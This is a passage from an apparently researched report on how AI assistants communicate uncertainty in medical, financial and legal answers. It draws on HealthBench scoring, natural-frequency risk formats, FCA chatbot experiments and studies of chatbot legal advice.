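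Developers need some way to test whether a model hedges and asks questions when it should. One widely used test is OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. Doctors wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all according to the National Law Review's *HealthBench* article. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and another LLM decides whether the answer meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula:

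score = total points of all the criteria met / total points of the positive criteria

Two of HealthBench's seven themes are responding under uncertainty and seeking context. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first, in which a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to provide more information. The answer earns five points for hedging where the cause is uncertain, and another five for responding to the request and recommending professional advice.

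The criteria can also penalize an answer for leaving out urgent advice. In another example, a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, and their blood pressure is falling. An answer gets ten points for telling the user to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two, and loses ten if it doesn't direct them to emergency help at all. It gets seven points for mentioning fluids and eight for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. An answer that mentioned fluids but gave no specific dose and didn't direct the user to emergency help scored (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. Opening with the call for help would have raised its score to 17/25, or 0.68.

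The criteria can reward a model for asking about missing details, and in an example about tuberculosis, an answer earned five points for not asking for unnecessary ones. Models have done poorly on this part of the test. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), an untrained baseline scored 0.23 on context awareness, which includes asking clarifying questions, and at least 0.54 on each of the other four skills. Training with rewards based on similar criteria raised the context awareness score to 0.50.

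These scores show whether an answer contains a suitable hedge, but not whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy or what a patient would do next. A model gets credit for a good question even though nobody replies to it, so the test can't show whether a patient would misunderstand or ignore the question.

The Oxford experiment gives a reason to worry about this gap, although it didn't test HealthBench. When Bean and colleagues repeated it with an LLM playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. Simulated patients and real people also found different scenarios hard. Scores on medical exam questions were a poor guide to how real users would do, and in some cases were above 80% when real users scored below 20%.

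### Separating the patient's risk from the assistant's doubt

A medical answer often involves two kinds of uncertainty at once, namely the patient's chance of having or developing a disease and the chance that the assistant is wrong. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her screening mammogram was abnormal and asks whether she has cancer. A typical vague answer would be:

> An abnormal mammogram can be a sign of breast cancer, but many abnormal results turn out to be harmless. I'm not a doctor, so I recommend following up with your healthcare provider.

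If an assistant tells a woman that women in her situation "sometimes" have cancer, she can't tell whether that means one in 100 or one in three. Nor can she tell whether the assistant is vague because the risk is uncertain or because it lacks the figures. A confidence score could make this worse. If the assistant correctly puts her risk at 9% and the screen shows "90% confident" below it, she might be frightened into thinking she has a 90% chance of cancer. The young people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what such a score meant when the question was about a drug's side effects.

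Research on talking to patients offers a better way to state the risk. Hoffrage and Koller (2015), in *Chances and risks in medical risk communication*, use mammography to show how often people misunderstand test results. Suppose that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, that the test detects 90% of cancers, and that it also gives an abnormal result for 9% of women without cancer. Many readers will conclude that an abnormal result means a 90% chance of cancer. Natural frequencies, which count people instead of using percentages, make the right answer easier to see:

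- Of 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them get an abnormal result.
- Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also get an abnormal result.
- So 98 women get an abnormal result, and 9 of the 98 have cancer, or about 9%.

The assistant could then answer:

> Most women with an abnormal screening result don't have cancer. Out of 98 women with a result like this, about 9 have cancer and 89 don't. That is the average for everyone screened, and your own risk could be higher or lower. I'm confident that you need the follow-up tests, but I can't estimate your risk without knowing what's in the report. Does it give a BI-RADS category? If it's 4 or 5, the scan looks more suspicious, and I'd suggest calling the clinic today to ask how soon they can see you.

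In the first paragraph, the assistant gives the patient's risk. In the second, it explains what it doesn't know and asks for the detail that would change its answer most. The figures are illustrative, and a real assistant would need reliable ones for women her age.

When describing a treatment, an assistant should give absolute risks. If a drug lowers the chance of a stroke over ten years from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100, an assistant could truthfully write that it cuts the risk by a quarter, but "one fewer stroke for every 100 people who take it" is easier to weigh against the side effects. *Evidence-based health information and risk competence* (Mühlhauser, Albrecht and Steckelberg, 2015) argues that patients should get numbers for the chances of benefit, no benefit and side effects, and that the options should include doing nothing.

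The evidence for natural frequencies is fairly good. *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students* cites an effect of 0.69 standard deviations and recommends the format for both patients and doctors. There is less evidence for fact boxes, short tables of benefits and harms that often use natural frequencies. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline group found only two small trials and made no clear recommendation.

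Much less is known about how an AI should express doubt about its own answer. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review of research on trust in AI, found only three studies of how systems communicate certainty. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a trial with surgical patients, those who got a structured explanation of what they could and couldn't learn from AI-related information felt less uncertain about it than those who got general support. Members of the public who advised the researchers said that unexplained uncertainty could make people anxious, but that hearing who was responsible for checking the information was more reassuring. For the woman with the abnormal mammogram, this suggests that the assistant should name the clinic that will do the follow-up tests, as well as admit that it can't estimate her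 risk.

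## Financial and legal advice

Answers about money combine more kinds of uncertainty than medical answers, which can mix the patient's risk with the assistant's doubt about its own knowledge. The assistant may be unsure of a fact, such as a tax allowance, or it may know too little about the user's circumstances. If the question is about investing, there is also the uncertainty of future returns, which nobody knows.

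### Three kinds of doubt in one savings question

Suppose someone in the UK has £2,400 they won't need for a year and asks whether to put it in a savings account paying 4% or in a fund that buys company shares. The savings account would earn £96.

The assistant may be unsure of the Personal Savings Allowance, the amount of interest a saver can earn before paying tax. The user can look up the figure on the government's website. The allowance also matters very little here, because even without it, 20% tax on £96 of interest would be £19.20.

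The assistant also doesn't know whether the user has credit card debt, and it has to ask because it can't find this on any website. If the user owes £2,400 at 25%, paying it off would save about £600 a year, more than six times what the savings account would earn.

Finally, suppose the share fund returns between −20% and +30% in nine years out of ten. The £2,400 could then become anything from £1,920 to £3,120. The assistant can't learn the outcome in advance from a website or the user, so the best it can do is give the range and help the user decide whether they could bear the loss.

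| Doubt about | What would reduce it | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| The tax allowance | Checking an official source | "I think a basic-rate taxpayer can earn £1,000 of interest tax-free. You can check on GOV.UK, but with £96 of interest it will hardly affect your choice." |
| The user's circumstances | Asking the user | "Do you owe anything on a credit card? If you do, paying it off would probably save you more than the savings account would earn." |
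| Future returns | Nothing available today | "In about 18 years out of 20, the fund would turn £2,400 into somewhere between £1,920 and £3,120. Could you cope with losing £480?" |

The user couldn't tell from "60% confident" alone whether to check GOV.UK, mention the credit card or keep more money in cash. The assistant should word its uncertainty about returns especially carefully, because people in the insurance-cost experiment relied less on the AI when its uncertainty came from chance, even though chance affects their own guesses just as much.

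### An experiment on choosing a savings account

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has tested LLM-written guidance on a similar question. In *Money talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) asked 9,305 UK adults to imagine that they had emergency savings and could put aside another £200 a month. In this scenario, they wouldn't need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. They chose between an easy-access account, a fixed-term account, a cash ISA (a tax-free savings account) and a regular saver, which was the right choice.

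The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of guidance:

- a page of questions and answers written by people, like those on guidance websites
- the same page with the option of opening a chatbot called MoneyChatter
- MoneyChatter alone

MoneyChatter showed participants text that an LLM had written in advance, under instructions not to give financial advice. It looked like a live chatbot, but participants couldn't type their own questions and could only click on three follow-up questions. Nobody told them that an LLM had written the text.

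| | Page only | Page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Right answers about savings accounts | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Right answers about the tax allowance | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| Right answers about compound interest | 87% | 88% | 86% |
| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |

Adding the chatbot to the page made no difference to people's choices, while replacing the page with the chatbot made them considerably worse. One reason is that about a quarter of the people with only the chatbot never opened it, so they saw no guidance. But even those who opened it and clicked on at least one follow-up question chose the right account only 40% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues suspect the chatbot's larger blocks of text were harder to use. They also think people did worse on the tax allowance because the chatbot introduced it without capital letters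 or its usual abbreviation, PSA, so people may not have recognized the term later.

Knowing the facts wasn't enough to choose well. Among people who saw only the page, 92% could tell an easy-access account from a regular saver, but only 49% picked the right account for the person they were playing. There was a similar gap in the Oxford experiment on symptoms, where participants' answers left out relevant conditions that the models' responses had included. A warning that the tax allowance might be out of date would do little to help someone who knows the allowance but can't match an account to their own plans.

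People who had seen the chatbot were also more likely to say they would use one for future financial decisions, including those who had only the chatbot and made the worst choices. As with trust ratings, what people say about a system can be a poor guide to whether it helped them.

The experiment compared ways of presenting sound guidance, but every group saw the same amount of uncertainty, so it can't show whether a hedge or a range would have improved anyone's choice. It also gave everyone the saver's circumstances in advance, whereas a real assistant would have to ask for them.

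### What young investors believe about AI

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey from 24 July 2026 of 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. More of them trusted AI tools (56%) than television and radio (47%), the press (46%) or social media influencers (29%).

Most respondents already knew what a general disclaimer would tell them, as 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood that they should check the sources it refers to. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI tells them. Since 86% and 38% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have thought this and also understood that they should check sources, if everyone answered both questions.

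Their mistakes about what happens when advice goes wrong may matter more, because a user who expects compensation has less reason to check. Almost half (44%) wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly thought they could get compensation from the UK's compensation scheme or its financial ombudsman. In the earlier example, a check costs £10 and catches 80% of errors. If an error could lose the user £500, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.5%. A user who expects to get £400 of that back will think it worthwhile only above 12.5%, and may skip a check they needed.

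An assistant could correct this belief by writing "if this goes wrong, you probably won't be able to claim compensation". That would give users new information, unlike "AI can make mistakes", though the survey didn't test either sentence. The wording would have to suit the product, because the FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots but probably would regulate a tool built to give financial advice. The FCA also advises investors that AI can supply historical data but can't predict how an investment will perform.

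### How people judge financial advice that admits risk

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested how the style of advice and the name attached to it affect people's opinions. Their 285 US participants read about financial decisions that differed in three ways:

- stakes, meaning how large and lasting the consequences are (travel insurance has low stakes, and graduate school has high ones)
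- external uncertainty, meaning how far the result depends on unpredictable events such as market movements
- verifiability, meaning whether an established principle favours one choice, as with paying off expensive debt

The study used eight scenarios, one for each combination. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote neutral, analytical advice for each, and the researchers rewrote it in the styles of a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Some participants saw the correct source above the advice, some saw the wrong one and some saw none. Each participant rated four pieces of advice on ten seven-point scales.

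People rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of the ten scales, including trust (by 0.24 standard deviations) and comfort with following the advice (by 0.23). The two styles didn't differ significantly on the tenth scale, which measured how well the advice acknowledged risks and uncertainties. The AI style's lower trust rating therefore doesn't seem to be due to advice that hid risks or dwelt on them.

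A second paper on the experiment, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), looks at how the ratings relate to each other and to the type of decision. People's ratings for acknowledging risk were 0.31 standard deviations higher when the result depended on unpredictable events, and their ratings of concern about harm were 0.44 higher when the stakes were high. Both ratings were lower when an established principle favoured one choice. This suggests that people notice when a financial decision is risky. But each combination of these features had only one scenario, so the comparison between high and low stakes is between two sets of four scenarios that also differ in subject. Kapadia and colleagues note that they didn't design the experiment to estimate general effects of these differences.

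When people thought the advice acknowledged risk well, they also rated its quality slightly higher. After Kapadia and colleagues accounted for the other ratings, acknowledging risk had no significant link with trust or willingness to follow the advice. In a separate task where people ranked all three styles, 51% named acknowledgement of risks and uncertainties as a reason for their ranking.

Admitting risk in financial advice therefore seems to do little harm to trust, much like putting a range around an official statistic. However, the evidence is only a correlation between ratings that people gave at the same time. The experiment also used only advice that was meant to be sound, so it can't show whether stating risk more clearly would help anyone reject a bad recommendation.

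### Three kinds of doubt in a legal question

Legal uncertainty can come from jurisdiction (which place's law applies), missing facts, or law that the courts haven't settled. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can involve all three. A worker shouts "I resign, effective immediately" during an argument with a manager and walks out, and the question is whether the worker still has a job.

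GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer, from 2023, opened with a disclaimer that it wasn't a lawyer. GPT-5.5's, from 2026, opened with "Assuming you're in California", which the question hadn't mentioned, and then said that the employer might very likely treat this as an immediate resignation. Stating the assumption is much better than making it silently, because a worker in Texas can see that the answer may not apply. But lay users may not realize how much the law varies by location, so it would be safer to ask where the user works.

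| Source of doubt | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | "Which country or state do you work in? The answer may depend on it." |
| Missing facts | "Have you spoken to your employer since? It could matter if you quickly told them you didn't mean it." |
| Unsettled law | "Judges can disagree about whether words shouted in anger count as a resignation. I can't predict how your case would end, so if you want to keep the job, tell your employer in writing today." |

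As with future returns, users can't look up a definite answer to an unsettled legal question. The assistant can still suggest a step that makes sense whichever way a court would decide.

An assistant should also make clear whether the courts haven't decided a point or it just doesn't know what they decided. A tenant who reads "it's not clear whether your landlord can do this" may stop looking for an answer that a housing charity could give in five minutes. General hedges such as "It's not clear", which Kim and colleagues used in their medical experiment, suit unsettled law, while "I'm not sure" is better when the assistant doesn't know the answer.

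### Facts that users leave out

Lay users often don't know which facts matter to a legal question. *LexPilot* (2026) tested this with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. Each read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory to a legal assistant and asked whether the claim would succeed. The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, in descriptions of similar length. With eight people in each group, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the result is consistent with the medical conversations in which patients never mentioned where the pain was.

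Real users may give even less information. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analysed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people put to GPT-4 through a Czech legal organization, and 70% of them contained no facts about a case. Many didn't need any, because 65% of all the questions asked for general information. That leaves at least 5% of all the questions that asked for advice on a situation the user hadn't described.

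Assistants don't reliably ask for facts that users leave out. Escher and colleagues had four attorneys each review ten chatbot conversations in their own field (immigration, foreclosure or personal injury), and in all three fields the attorneys found that the chatbots failed to ask for necessary facts. One attorney noted that people who have been in a car accident tend to mention broken bones, and that the chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries. When users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, several chatbots suggested ways to do it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The reviewing attorney would first have asked about the family's finances and whether delaying the sale would help them at all.

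An assistant's questions about a legal problem can also put the user at risk. An immigration attorney objected when a chatbot asked whether the user had overstayed a visa or had ever been arrested, because what a user types into a chatbot doesn't have the same confidentiality protection as what a client tells a lawyer. An assistant can reduce this risk by explaining which facts would change the answer without asking the user to reveal them. It could write, for example, "if you have ever overstayed a visa, speak to an immigration lawyer before you send this form".

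### What lawyers think an assistant should say

For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, including practising attorneys, law professors and law students. They based 33 cases on questions from an online legal forum and legal practice, and showed the experts seven ways an assistant could respond. These ranged from warning the user or refusing to answer, through giving general information and helping the user think about the question, to recommending specific actions.

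The experts disagreed about individual cases but generally preferred that an assistant give information rather than a definite legal judgement. Some suggested that it ask follow-up questions and help the user work out what to ask a lawyer. They listed 25 things that should affect the response, including where the user lives, how much the question leaves unclear, and whether the user could realistically follow the advice. They also thought an assistant should probe the user's account of the facts, as a lawyer would.

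These are informed opinions, and no lay person used the responses to make a decision. Lawyers also have an interest in the outcome, since people whose questions an assistant declines may become their clients. But their preference for follow-up questions fits the evidence that lay users leave out important facts.

Current assistants often go beyond giving legal information. Escher and colleagues built a test from 65 court cases about people who gave legal advice without a licence, and ran it on 23 models from 2023 to 2026. Using another LLM to classify the responses, they found that 58% gave advice that requires a licence by the courts' standards, and that newer models gave such advice more often. The models recommended a lawyer or legal aid organization in 81% of responses. Newer models seemed to make this recommendation less often, but the trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077).

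The fall within a conversation was much clearer. Between the first response and the second, 22 of the 23 models became less likely to recommend a lawyer, typically by about 13 percentage points. Perhaps the models didn't repeat the recommendation because they had already made it. But a user who returns to the chat only to get a document drafted may have forgotten it.

A recommendation to see a lawyer is also harder to follow than one to call a pharmacist, because lawyers are expensive. Suppose an hour with a solicitor costs £200 and would catch 90% of errors, and the assistant's answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. By the rule for when checking pays, the hour is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than:

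£200 / (0.2 × 0.9) ≈ £1,110

The stakes in an eviction or a deportation far outweigh a solicitor's fee, but those in a dispute over a £600 deposit don't. For the deposit, the assistant would do better to name a free advice service than to end with "consult a solicitor".

### Whether people would act on a lawyer's advice or an LLM's

Lawyers tend to express more doubt than chatbots, which may put lay people off. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK about short pieces of advice on traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote half of the advice, and specialist lawyers wrote the other half. In each of the first two experiments, participants read advice on 18 cases and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

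| | LLM's advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the LLM's advice than on a lawyer's, and the second experiment confirmed this. The difference was no longer significant when people knew the source. Labelling advice as an LLM's didn't make people noticeably more cautious, so the label isn't a reliable warning. In a third experiment, 110 people were only a little better than chance at telling which advice came from a lawyer, with a discrimination score of 0.59.

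The lawyer and the LLM handled doubt very differently in one case, where a landlord had threatened to evict a tenant for keeping a dog after saying a dog would be fine. The lawyer explained that the promise might not count if the lease required changes to be in writing, and that without such a clause the tenant had an argument, though a hard one to make. The tenant could then check the lease for that clause. The LLM wrote that the outcome "depends on the specifics of the agreement, relevant laws, and potential legal recourse", which is true of almost any dispute and gives the tenant nothing specific to check.

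Schneiders and colleagues suggest that lawyers' caution and LLMs' confident tone may have contributed to the LLM's higher ratings, but they didn't test this. The LLM's answers were also shorter and used more complex language, which people may have taken for expertise. Nobody checked whether the advice was accurate, so people weren't necessarily wrong to rate the LLM higher.

This result seems to conflict with the financial experiment, where people preferred a planner's style to an AI's, but people may like a professional's tone more than the caution that comes with it. In the financial experiment, the researchers wrote the planner's version themselves and gave it the same content as the AI's, whereas the lawyers wrote their own answers and included the conditions and exceptions they thought necessary.

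### What researchers have tested on decisions

Researchers have tested more signals of doubt on financial decisions than on legal ones, counting the studies from earlier sections. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies covers.

| Signal | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Reliance on estimates of house prices and insurance costs | – |
| Visual display of uncertainty | Accuracy of decisions about credit | – |
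| Declining to advise | Personal-finance choices | Ratings only |
| Hedge in words | – | Reliance in a trivia game |
| Statement of risk | Ratings only | – |
| Label naming the source | Ratings only | Ratings only |
| Clarifying questions | – | Lawyers' opinions only |

The FCA experiment measured decisions, but it compared a chatbot with a web page rather than different ways of showing doubt. None of the legal studies measured what a lay person would do about a real dispute. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer experiment used law-school admission questions, but these test logic and require no legal knowledge.

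### What carries over from medical questions and puzzles

Some results depend more on how people read and write than on the subject. People disagree about what "likely" means, and in trivia games they take an unhedged answer as certain. They probably read sentences about tax the same way. Patients leave out important symptoms, and *LexPilot* found the same problem in legal questions. Counting cases, as in "9 of 98 women", should also make investment risks easier to understand, though savers would need to know whether the count is of years or of investors.

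Sources should help users check financial facts much as a package leaflet helps them check a dose, because a fact such as a tax allowance is a single figure on an official page. Sources will probably help less with law, because a tenant who opens the right statute may not understand it, or may not know that a court has since interpreted it differently.

The size of the benefits is much less likely to carry over. Kim and colleagues' medical questions had only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one left the right one, but someone who rejects a wrong strategy for a court case still doesn't know the right one. The disclaimer that seemed to help on logic questions may also help less when the answer depends on a law the user has never seen.

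Results from games in which players learn the right answer after every round apply least here, because legal disputes can take months to resolve and investment results are a poor guide to whether the advice was good. Suppose a share fund does better than a savings account in 65 years out of 100. If an assistant recommends the fund to 100 people who can invest for decades, about 35 of them will probably regret it after a year in which the fund does worse. The same recommendation would be bad advice for 100 people who need the money next year, but about 65 of them would probably be pleased with it.
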